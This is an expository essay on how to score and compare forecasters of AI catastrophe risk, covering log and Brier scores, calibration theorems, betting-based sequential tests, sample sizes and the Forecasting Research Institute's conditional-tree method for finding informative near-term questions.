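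The drawback is that anyone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can make up for. Jewson thinks the penalty is deserved, because nobody can be completely certain. That seems too harsh for a survey, where people may type 0 to mean "far below 1%", or a badly worded question may resolve "yes" on a technicality. Even without zeros, one unexpected event can dominate a forecaster's record. If an event happens, someone who gave it 0.01% falls 4.6 nats behind someone who gave it 1%, and needs about 460 non-events to catch up.

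Capping the log score's penalty in the obvious way makes the rule improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study on training language models to forecast events, considers a log score with a floor. If the forecaster gave less than 0.1% to what happened, the score is calculated as if the forecast had been 0.1%. Suppose a researcher believes a risk is 0.2%. She expects a penalty of 0.0144 nats if she reports 0.2%, but only 0.0138 if she reports zero, because she then gets no penalty when the event doesn't happen and the floor limits the penalty when it does. With this floor, anyone whose belief is below about 0.27% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting zero.

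A better solution is to treat every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, and every forecast above 99.9% as 99.9%, *whichever way the question resolves*. Reporting zero then has no advantage over reporting 0.1%, and the rule stays proper. However, the rule no longer distinguishes between people whose estimates are all below the minimum, so the minimum should be lower than any probability the record is meant to test.

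Serafini and colleagues say that the choice of rule should depend on how people will use the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) formalize this link in *Proper Calibeating*. Every decision that relies on a forecast generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the harm from acting on the forecast. An authority that takes precautions whenever a risk exceeds 1% will act differently on forecasts of 0.1% and 2%, but the same on 50% and 50.9%. Many decisions about AI catastrophes probably have similarly low thresholds, because the possible losses are so large. That favours the log score, with a minimum forecast, as the main rule. The Brier score is still worth reporting, partly because it splits into parts that are easy to interpret.

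### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If group k contains a share w of all the forecasts, its stated probability is p, the share of its events that happened is f, and the share of all events that happened is b, then

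Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where the sums run over the groups. The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if each group's events happened as often as stated. The second is discrimination, which is large if the groups differ a lot in how often their events happened. (Murphy called it "resolution".) Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters can do nothing about it.

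Ana, Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from the first section, answered the same 100 questions, and 20 of the events happened. Their base-rate uncertainty is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben (5% or 80%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Cleo (30% or 95%) | 0.0545 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.1245 |

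Ben made 80 forecasts in a group where 5% of the events happened and 20 in a group where 80% did, so his discrimination is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Cleo sorts the events in the same way, so her discrimination is also 0.09. She gets a better score than Ana, even though Cleo is poorly calibrated and Ana is perfectly calibrated.

Ana always states the base rate, so her discrimination is zero and her score equals the base-rate uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recommends this score as the benchmark a useful forecaster has to beat. The benchmark is especially important for rare events. If only 1% of events happen, someone who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than Ben's 0.07 but requires only knowing the base rate.

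One way to correct for this is a skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ benchmark score), which is 0 for Ana, 0.22 for Cleo and 0.56 for Ben. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that a skill score is not strictly proper if the benchmark comes from the same questions, though the problem disappears as the number of questions grows. Organisers can avoid it by taking the base rate from earlier data. Luck can also distort all of these figures when each group contains few forecasts, so the next section covers how many questions a record needs.

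Cleo's calibration error is easy to correct while she is still forecasting. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, propose replacing each of her forecasts with the share of events that happened when she gave the same number before. If her "30%" events have happened 5% of the time so far, her next 30% becomes 5%. They prove that in the long run this removes the penalty for her miscalibration, whatever pattern the events follow.

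### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Ana had to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without it. Using only past forecasts and outcomes, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the paper took seven years to publish because several journals rejected it on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

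A later method by Foster and Hart makes it easier to see why this is true. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as multiples of 10%, and tracks how often the events given each number happen. Suppose the events she gave 30% have happened too often, and the events she gave 40% have happened too rarely. For the next event she picks one of these two numbers at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the two errors. If the event happens, a forecast of 40% improves her record and a forecast of 30% makes it worse. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. Either way, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel, so her errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. If one of her numbers is already exactly right, she uses that. Otherwise she can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, because events given 0% can't happen too rarely and events given 100% can't happen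 too often.

Hart's own proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew the rule that determines the weather, including any element of chance, she could announce the correct probability each day and be calibrated. The theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every possible rule. Hart also shows that N³ rounds are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, so 1,000 rounds are enough to reduce it to ten percentage points.

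The random choice is essential because an opponent who can predict the next forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it whenever the forecast is 50% or more. The forecaster would then be badly calibrated forever. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster picks at random after the outcome is fixed. The forecaster also needs a long series of questions and has to learn each answer before making many more forecasts.

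Surveys of AI researchers rarely meet these conditions. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their forecasts in 2022, before they could learn from any of the outcomes. The monthly LEAP panel comes closer, but it has far fewer than 1,000 rounds. The theorem therefore gives little reason to suspect that anyone in these studies has faked their calibration. One easier way to fake it is to choose the questions and give 50% both to an event and to its not happening, so that exactly half of the forecasts come true.

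Stricter tests don't solve the problem in principle. A forecaster without any knowledge can pass even if an organiser checks calibration separately on cyberattacks, biology and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test produces a result after a fixed number of rounds and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows only how the test works can pass it too. Shmaya later extended this to tests with no time limit.

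Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. But it examines the forecaster's whole method, including what she would have predicted if events had gone differently. A computer program might be able to supply all of these predictions, but a human researcher can't.

Foster and Hart conclude in their 2022 paper that experts should be tested by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. No strategy can force the Brier score down to zero. If each event has an independent 50% chance, for example, nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 in the long run. Calibration is still useful because it lets people take a forecaster's numbers at face value. Foster and Hart prove in their 2026 paper that decision makers who always act on calibrated forecasts will, in the long run, have no reason to wish they had responded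 differently to any of the numbers.

### Comparing rivals on the same questions

The Brier score has no natural pass mark either. A score of 0.07 could be excellent or mediocre depending on how predictable the events were, which nobody knows in advance. For this reason, Foster and Vohra say proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the base-rate uncertainty is the same for both, so any difference between their Brier scores must come from calibration or discrimination.

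Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test that makes more use of the rival by grouping questions according to the probabilities both forecasters gave. If one says 40% and the other says 30% on the same set of questions, the events can't happen at both rates, so with enough questions at least one forecaster will fail.

Ana passes an ordinary calibration test but fails this one badly when she is compared with Ben. On 80 questions, Ana said 20% and Ben said 5%, and 5% of the events happened. On another 20, Ana said 20% and Ben said 80%, and 80% of the events happened.

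Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass the test whatever the rivals do, and that one who doesn't know them will fail against such a rival except in a narrow set of cases. The second guarantee is weak for AI risk because it depends on a rival who knows the true probabilities, and probably nobody does. According to Foster and Vohra, Olszewski and Sandroni also showed that if no forecaster knows the true probabilities, all of them can pass a test designed to identify one who does. A comparison can still show which researcher has been more accurate, but even that researcher's forecasts may be poor.

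Organisers can make the comparison more informative by including baselines that need no expertise, such as always forecasting the historical base rate or extending recent trends. A researcher who doesn't score better than these baselines has not shown any special insight into the questions. Organisers should also give everyone the same questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants got different random selections of the shorter-run questions, so a direct comparison of two people can use only the questions both answered.

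## How many resolved questions are needed

When two people forecast the same events, one of them almost always gets a better score, even if they are equally good. An organiser needs enough resolved questions to tell whether the winner was skilled or lucky, and can estimate the number before anyone makes a forecast. For small probabilities, it is in the hundreds.

### Scoring as a bet

Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing forecasters by betting against them at their own odds. Suppose Dora gives each event in a long series a 1% chance, and Emil gives each a 0.1% chance. Dora starts with $1 and stakes everything she has on each question, at prices Emil considers fair. An event multiplies her money by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a non-event multiplies it by 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991. By Emil's probabilities, she can expect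 to have

0.001 × (0.01/0.001) + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

dollar after the first bet, so he thinks she will neither gain nor lose on average.

Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability Dora gave to what happened divided by the probability Emil gave. If she turns $1 into $20, an onlooker who started out undecided should favour her over Emil by 20 to 1. Shafer also shows that if Dora's probabilities are right, betting this way makes the logarithm of her money grow fastest on average.

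Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so it is easy to see how many questions Dora needs. If she is right, she gains an average of 0.01407 nats per question, the extra log penalty calculated earlier for saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1%.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20 = 2.996 nats, so she needs 2.996/0.01407 ≈ 213 questions. If Emil is right and bets against Dora, his average gain is only

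0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = −0.00230 + 0.00904 = 0.00674 nats,

and he needs 445. He earns less than 1% on each non-event and loses nine-tenths of his money whenever an event happens.

The same calculation works for any pair of forecasts. If the right probability is q and the rival forecast is p, the average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The table rounds up the number of questions.

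| Forecasts | Who is right | Average gain per question (nats) | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 1% | 0.0141 | 213 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0067 | 445 |
| 10% and 0.1% | 10% | 0.367 | 9 |
| 10% and 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0997 | 31 |
| 40% and 20% | 40% | 0.105 | 29 |
| 40% and 20% | 20% | 0.092 | 33 |

The worried researcher and the sceptic from the first section, who put the risk at 10% and 0.1%, could settle their disagreement in 31 questions or fewer if it were about a repeatable event, but extinction gives them only one question.

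These counts are averages, and luck matters a lot when events are rare. Even if Dora is exactly right, we should expect only about two events in 213 questions.

| Events in 213 questions | Chance, if Dora is right | Dora's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | $0.15 |
| 1 | 25% | $1.47 |
| 2 | 27% | $14.80 |
| 3 or more | 36% | $150 or more |

So she has a 36% chance of reaching $20 by then, and a 12% chance of a record that favours Emil by about 7 to 1. She needs about 430 questions for an 80% chance of reaching $20.

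The calculation also assumes that one of them has exactly the right probability. If the events happen 0.39% of the time, Dora's gains and losses cancel out, and no number of questions will separate the two. This is the correct result, because at that rate their forecasts are equally good by the log score.

### Ordinary probabilities need long records too

Even when questions have less extreme probabilities, 100 of them may not be enough to show which forecaster is better. Metaculus's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulates a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, competing against rivals whose forecasts contain random errors. With 50 questions, a rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average won about 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found the perfect forecaster significantly better less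 than half of the time.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) provides a rule of thumb for the Brier score. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, luck gives the difference between their average scores over N questions a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, that is 0.01, so the scores have to differ by more than 0.02 (two standard deviations) before luck becomes a poor explanation. But a forecaster who is off by 0.1 scores on average only 0.1² = 0.01 worse than one who knows the true probabilities, so 100 questions would usually be too few to tell them apart. The expected difference reaches two standard deviations when 0.1² = 2 × 0.1/√N, which gives N = 400.

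A commenter on the Metaculus simulation asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions can't reveal it. It may not matter for forecasts of 50% and 55%, but it often does for AI risk, where probabilities of 1% and 0.1% can justify very different precautions.

According to *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, by the company FutureSearch, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Writing that many is no longer a serious obstacle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents produced 1,499 usable questions on world events within a week in 2025, and other agents resolved them a few months later. About 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

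Mistakes in resolving the questions are a bigger problem for rare events. An expert who checked 100 of the automatic resolutions found one "yes" that should have been "no". One case is too few to give a reliable rate, but suppose 1% of non-events get a false "yes". Events with a true chance of 0.1% would then seem to happen about 1.1% of the time, and Dora would score better even though Emil was right. When the probabilities are small, somebody should check every "yes" by hand, which is not much work because there will be so few.

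### What quiet years prove

How much a year without an AI catastrophe counts as evidence against people who give high estimates depends on when they expected one.

Suppose the worried researcher's 10% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over the 74 years from the end of 2026. The yearly risk h then satisfies (1 − h)⁷⁴ = 0.9, so h is about 0.14%. She gives four quiet years a probability of 0.9943, and the sceptic, whose risk by 2100 is 0.1%, gives them 0.99995. The ratio is 1.006, so four quiet years should raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in the sceptic from 50% to 50.1%. At this rate, it would take about 2,100 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

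The table compares her with two invented forecasters who expect most of the danger soon.

| Risk by 2100 | Risk in the next four years | Onlooker's confidence in the sceptic after four quiet years | Forecaster's own remaining risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, spread evenly | 0.6% | 50.1% | 9.5% |
| 10%, mostly soon | 8% | 52% | 2.2% |
| 60%, mostly soon | 50% | 67% | 20% |

The forecaster in the middle row loses little credibility, because something with an 8% chance usually doesn't happen. But her estimate should fall from 10% to 2.2%, because she placed eight of her ten percentage points of risk in a period that is now over, and 0.02/0.92 = 2.2%. If she still says 10%, she has changed her mind about the timing or the later risk, and should explain why. The researcher who spread the risk evenly over time can still say 9.5% without having changed their mind.

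A record of long-run estimates should therefore include each person's probability for several dates. Without them, anyone can claim after a quiet decade that the danger was always going to come later. Even with them, a period without a catastrophe can provide 20-to-1 evidence against someone's estimate only if they gave a catastrophe at least a 95% chance within that period.

### Many questions about the same trend

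All of these counts assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of questions about AI. If progress is faster than expected, models will probably beat the forecasts on mathematics and programming tests in the same year, and companies' revenue from AI may well beat them too. A forecaster who guessed the pace correctly will then look right on many questions because of one good guess.

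The usual correction divides the number of questions, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between questions (strictly, between the differences in the two forecasters' scores on them). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has 38 resolved questions. If their correlation were 0.2, they would carry the weight of

38/(1 + 37 × 0.2) = 38/8.4 ≈ 4.5

independent questions. More questions of the same kind would hardly help. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains for repeated samples from AI models, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case. The 38th question adds only about a hundredth of an independent question. Telling a 40% forecaster from a 20% forecaster took 29 independent questions, and no number of questions with a correlation of 0.2 is worth that many. The correlation would have to be below about 0.034.

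The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. At 0.05 the 38 questions would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and at 0.5 to about two. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of e-sports, estimates the correlation by comparing how much results vary across many contests with how much they would vary if every game were independent. Nobody can do that for AI yet, because it requires many separate rounds and there has been only one history of AI progress since 2022. The study also warns that the formula treats every pair of trials as equally correlated, which may be wrong for trials far apart. Some of the tournament's questions are not about AI, so the correlation across the whole set may be lower than among the AI questions.

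Three of those AI questions show how much the correction can matter. They were about scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and language models did better than forecasters had expected on all three. Going by the probabilities the Forecasting Research Institute reports, experts had given the actual results 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times the probability that superforecasters had. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of the experts. If all three results followed from a single surprise about how fast language models were improving, the odds would be closer to 2.6 to 1, the average of the three ratios. The right figure is probably between the two.

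Medical surveys have the same difficulty with patients who share a doctor. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one of them. For AI questions, this suggests counting groups of questions that depend on the same trend, not individual questions, and enlarging the sample by adding new groups. The groups are not always obvious from the wording. Bosse and colleagues had a language model rate pairs of their questions for similarity, and it judged 70% of the pairs on the same topic to be about completely different things. But a question about one company's AI chips and a question about another company's chatbot can both depend on whether investors lose confidence.

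An organiser can also ask for forecasts that assume a particular pace of AI progress, such as the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack by 2029 if models reach a certain score by 2028. The organiser can then compare how well forecasters understand the consequences, even if they disagree about the pace. However, questions whose condition isn't met never get scored.

### Checking the record along the way

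People who run a forecasting panel will probably look at the results before question 445. With ordinary statistical tests, looking early and stopping if the result seems convincing makes false positives more likely. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions. A standard test at the 5% level should give a false positive, wrongly showing one forecaster to be better, 5% of the time. When the test could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 questions, the rate was 12%.

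Betting avoids this problem. If Emil is right, every bet Dora makes is fair, so her expected total stays at $1 however long she plays. If her chance of *ever* reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, she could plan to stop at $20 and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. She can therefore check her money after every question and stop whenever she likes, and the chance of wrongly discrediting Emil at the $20 mark is still at most 5%.

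The organiser can also add new questions as the record grows, provided Dora places each bet before the outcome is known and never stakes more than she has. Shafer suggests multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He likes the language of betting because everyone knows a bet can succeed through luck, whereas people often exaggerate the certainty of a conventional significance test.

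People usually want to know whether Dora is more accurate than Emil, not just whether his exact number is wrong. This is harder to show, because Emil could be wrong and still be closer than she is. In Henzi and Ziegel's test, she bets against the event rate at which both of them would get the same expected score. For the Brier score that rate is halfway between their forecasts, at 0.55%, so an event multiplies her money by only 0.01/0.0055 ≈ 1.8, instead of 10. If the true rate is 1%, she needs about 2,000 questions on average to reach 20 to 1, up from 213 when she was testing only Emil's exact number. With the log score the break-even rate is 0.39%, and she needs about 900.

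Real comparisons can take even longer. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. Las Vegas did better, but its lead became clear only after about 10,000 games. Their test compares forecasters' average performance over time. Henzi and Ziegel test the stricter hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good on every occasion, so rejecting it may show only that the other was better some of the time. The average is more useful for ranking researchers. An organiser with only one forecaster can test calibration itself as results come in, using the betting tests from Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*.

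A test that can be stopped at any time has somewhat less statistical power, and rare events make this worse. Henzi and Ziegel compared two models of rainfall at four airports. One model had extra information about how uncertain the weather was. Next-day warnings of heavy rain came up only 72 to 116 times per airport in the test data, and the extra information clearly improved them at just one airport. Questions about AI risk resolve less often than daily weather forecasts.

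The guarantee also requires Emil's forecasts to be up to date. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, everyone's forecasts date from 2022. A superforecaster who saw language models do unexpectedly well on one test would probably have raised their probabilities for the next, so betting against the old forecasts in sequence is unfair and can make the evidence of miscalibration look much too strong. A monthly panel such as LEAP can ask members to revise their forecasts as results arrive. When new forecasts are due before earlier questions resolve, Henzi and Ziegel split the questions into several series and average the winnings, which further reduces statistical power.

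### Short tests of forecasting skill

Psychologists have tried to find good forecasters without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. They measure how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 if the ranking is mostly noise and 1 if every question ranks people identically. The study by Zhu and colleagues that compared two ways of asking for forecasts used tests of only six questions each, on quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

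| | Stating probabilities for set values | Stating values for set probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha in the first survey, five tests | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| Alpha in the last survey, five tests | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of variation in accuracy predicted from the three surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

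A common target for alpha is 0.8. In the first survey, the right-hand format had a middle value of 0.66. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that this format would reach the target with about 12 questions, if the added questions were of the same quality. The left-hand format would need about 33. However, the right-hand format confused more people, some of whom entered their five values in the wrong order.

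Twelve questions is far fewer than 213 or 400, but the tests rank members of the public, who differ widely in skill. That is easier than comparing two people who may both be good, as the earlier calculations do. A numerical answer also gives more information than a "yes" or "no" because it shows how far off each forecast was.

Other tests replace some of the forecasting with puzzles that have known answers, so part of the score is available immediately. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which each puzzle depends on how the person did on the earlier ones. In the pilot, 170 people took tests of reasoning and numeracy and then answered 15 forecasting questions. The selected tests were strongly related to forecasting accuracy, both in the pilot and in a second study with more than 1,000 participants. *Forecasting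 forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that traits such as intelligence are useful predictors while a forecaster's record is short, but that past accuracy becomes the better predictor as the record grows.

The most developed version, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, takes an hour and combines puzzles with real forecasting questions. Its scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on other events. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored in the top quarter, so selecting only that quarter would exclude a third of them. A superforecaster who reviewed the test in the newsletter *Telling the Future* puts the share explained at just over 60%, presumably from a different version of the paper, and at about 40% for the puzzles alone. The reviewer adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

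An AI researcher could take such a test this week, and a poor result would be a reason to trust their probabilities less. But a good result would be little evidence that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because Zhu and colleagues' findings don't extend to risks that small.

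## Finding near-term questions that bear on the long-term risk

Someone can be good at forecasting exchange rates and still have a badly reasoned estimate of extinction risk. Testing that reasoning requires outcome proxies, which are near-term questions whose answers should change the long-run estimate. A question's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness as a proxy. Many people on forecasting platforms have bet on whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, but superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that the answer would barely change their estimates of extinction risk. To find better questions, the institute has interviewed experts one at a time and asked people who disagree to search together.

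### Asking experts what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the interviews, part of a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree starts with someone's current probability for the ultimate question, in this case whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. It then branches on whether earlier events happen, and each branch ends in the probability of extinction that the person would give in that case.

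The interviewers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts and three superforecasters. They first asked for a probability of extinction, then asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise it the most. Interviewees had to consider the event at least 10% likely, a rule meant to exclude dramatic but far-fetched ideas, though they still leaned towards them. After some brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate and said what their extinction estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer then repeated this for 2050 and 2070, or for earlier dates if the interviewee expected fast progress. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted.

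Staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee, for example, worried that AI would shut many people out of some important part of life, perhaps through blacklists, and that society would respond feebly. The question resolves "yes" if AI systems do any of five things in some country by 2030, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. The final wording omits the feeble response, which may have been what worried the interviewee most.

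Eight superforecasters then rated the 75 questions in a screening round, spending about a minute on each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. That list eventually contained 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, ten popular ones from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, the superforecasters gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took part, but they had less time and rated only three or six questions each.

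### How much an answer would tell

Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their estimate on another. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to calculate how fast Dora's money grows. Here the divergence is the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from replacing an old probability with a new one. The value of information is the average divergence across the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is.

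Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She thinks an indicator has a 30% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 20% if it did. Her two possible future estimates have to average out at her present one, so

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × r = 10%,

where r is her estimate if the indicator doesn't happen. That makes r about 5.7%. If she says she would stay at 10% after a "no", her numbers contradict each other.

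A "yes" is worth

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.0444 nats,

and the same calculation for a "no" gives 0.0119. The value of information is therefore 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119 ≈ 0.0216 nats.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the information the researcher would gain from learning the answer to the ultimate question, which is the most she could learn. If she gives extinction a 10% probability, that answer would provide −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325 nats. Her indicator provides about 6.7% of that, so it should resolve the same share of her uncertainty about extinction.

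An indicator scores well only if it is both reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. If the same indicator had a 3% chance instead of 30%, its share would fall to about 0.4%, even though a "yes" would still double her estimate. A terrible event can also be uninformative. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Her probability of an AI catastrophe is 3% whether or not the attack happens, so the question has no value of information for her.

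The measure reflects how a person believes two events are connected. If that belief is wrong, a question can score highly and still be uninformative about the real risk.

### Which questions came out on top

The interviews produced more informative questions, as judged by the superforecasters. Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. The interview questions were also more often about concrete harms and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

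The scores were low in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 averaged 1.2% of the maximum, and the superforecasters' best question for any date scored 6.34%, slightly less than the invented indicator above. The table shows each group's leading questions. "Chance" is the group's average probability that the event happens, and "share" is the average share of the maximum value of information.

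| Event | By | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: share | Experts: chance | Experts: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
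| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Expert panel expects cheap, extinction-level pathogens to become feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is very high, alignment looks hard and Congress pays little attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
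| No aligned human-level AI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

The experts learned most from questions about alignment, and the superforecasters from questions about harm that has already happened or is close to happening. The last row shows that the two groups can interpret the same event very differently. If no aligned human-level AI exists by 2070, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth, probably because they think such a world is likely to have no human-level AI at all.

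The questions that are most informative to the worried experts won't resolve for decades, which makes it hard to score people soon. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with only 0.63% for their 2030 questions (p = .043).

### How far to trust the ratings

With eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI shutting people out of money, voting and so on, but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question therefore scores 25% of the maximum possible for this person. The other seven scores average about 0.5%, well below the 3.55% in the table. This one answer also supplies more than a third of the combined score of the seven interview questions for 2030, so the ninefold advantage over platform questions depends considerably on it. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers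 in because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That's reasonable, but it may also be an answer the person wouldn't give on another day.

There is some evidence that this person's later answers were unusual for them. In the one-minute round two months earlier, their answers to the same question gave it a value of 1.8% of the maximum. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03. All of them rated the deep-learning revenue question as worthless in the first round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next. The ratings for later dates look far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but that comes largely from one person's strong opinion about AI killing a million people. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

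The one-minute ratings didn't enter the final scores, but they helped decide which questions were considered carefully. Five colleagues of the interviewers stood in for the experts at this stage, and they were poor at guessing what experts would find informative. A question about AI buying goods on its own made the shorter list only because the researchers drew it at random from the bottom half as a check, yet it ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the best of the 75 questions may therefore never have reached the careful round.

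The sample also makes it hard to tell why the groups differed. Of the 21 experts in the interviews, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The superforecasters who did the rating all put it below 1%. We can't tell whether they preferred questions about concrete harm because of their forecasting experience or because they were already sceptical about AI risk. No difference between any two questions was significant in either group after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order in the table is only a rough guide.

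Conditional forecasts may themselves be unreliable. Participants often began with impossible combinations, such as a 1% risk of extinction and a 30% chance of an event that would raise that risk to 5%. Those answers imply a 1.5% chance that the event and extinction both happen, which is higher than the total risk of extinction. The survey software flagged these errors and prompted participants for new answers. This could make the numbers consistent, but nobody knows how well people can predict what they would conclude from events decades away.

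The method is also labor-intensive. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each.

### Looking for a question that would settle the argument

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much the answer should reduce their disagreement. The institute measures disagreement by how much log score each person would gain by switching to the other's probability if the other were right. It calculates this for their present probabilities and again for each possible answer to the near-term question. It then averages the results for the two answers, weighting them by a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the near-term event (the geometric mean of their odds). The value of discrimination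 is the present disagreement minus this average. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux, and one with a negative value is a divergent crux.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in percentage points. Take the researcher above, who is at 10% and would move to 20% or 5.7%, and a sceptic who stays at 0.1% whatever happens. If both give the indicator a 30% chance, the expected gap between them is

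0.3 × 19.9 + 0.7 × 5.6 ≈ 9.9 points,

exactly what it is today. If the sceptic gives the indicator only a 10% chance, the compromise is about 18%, and the expected gap falls to 8.2 points.

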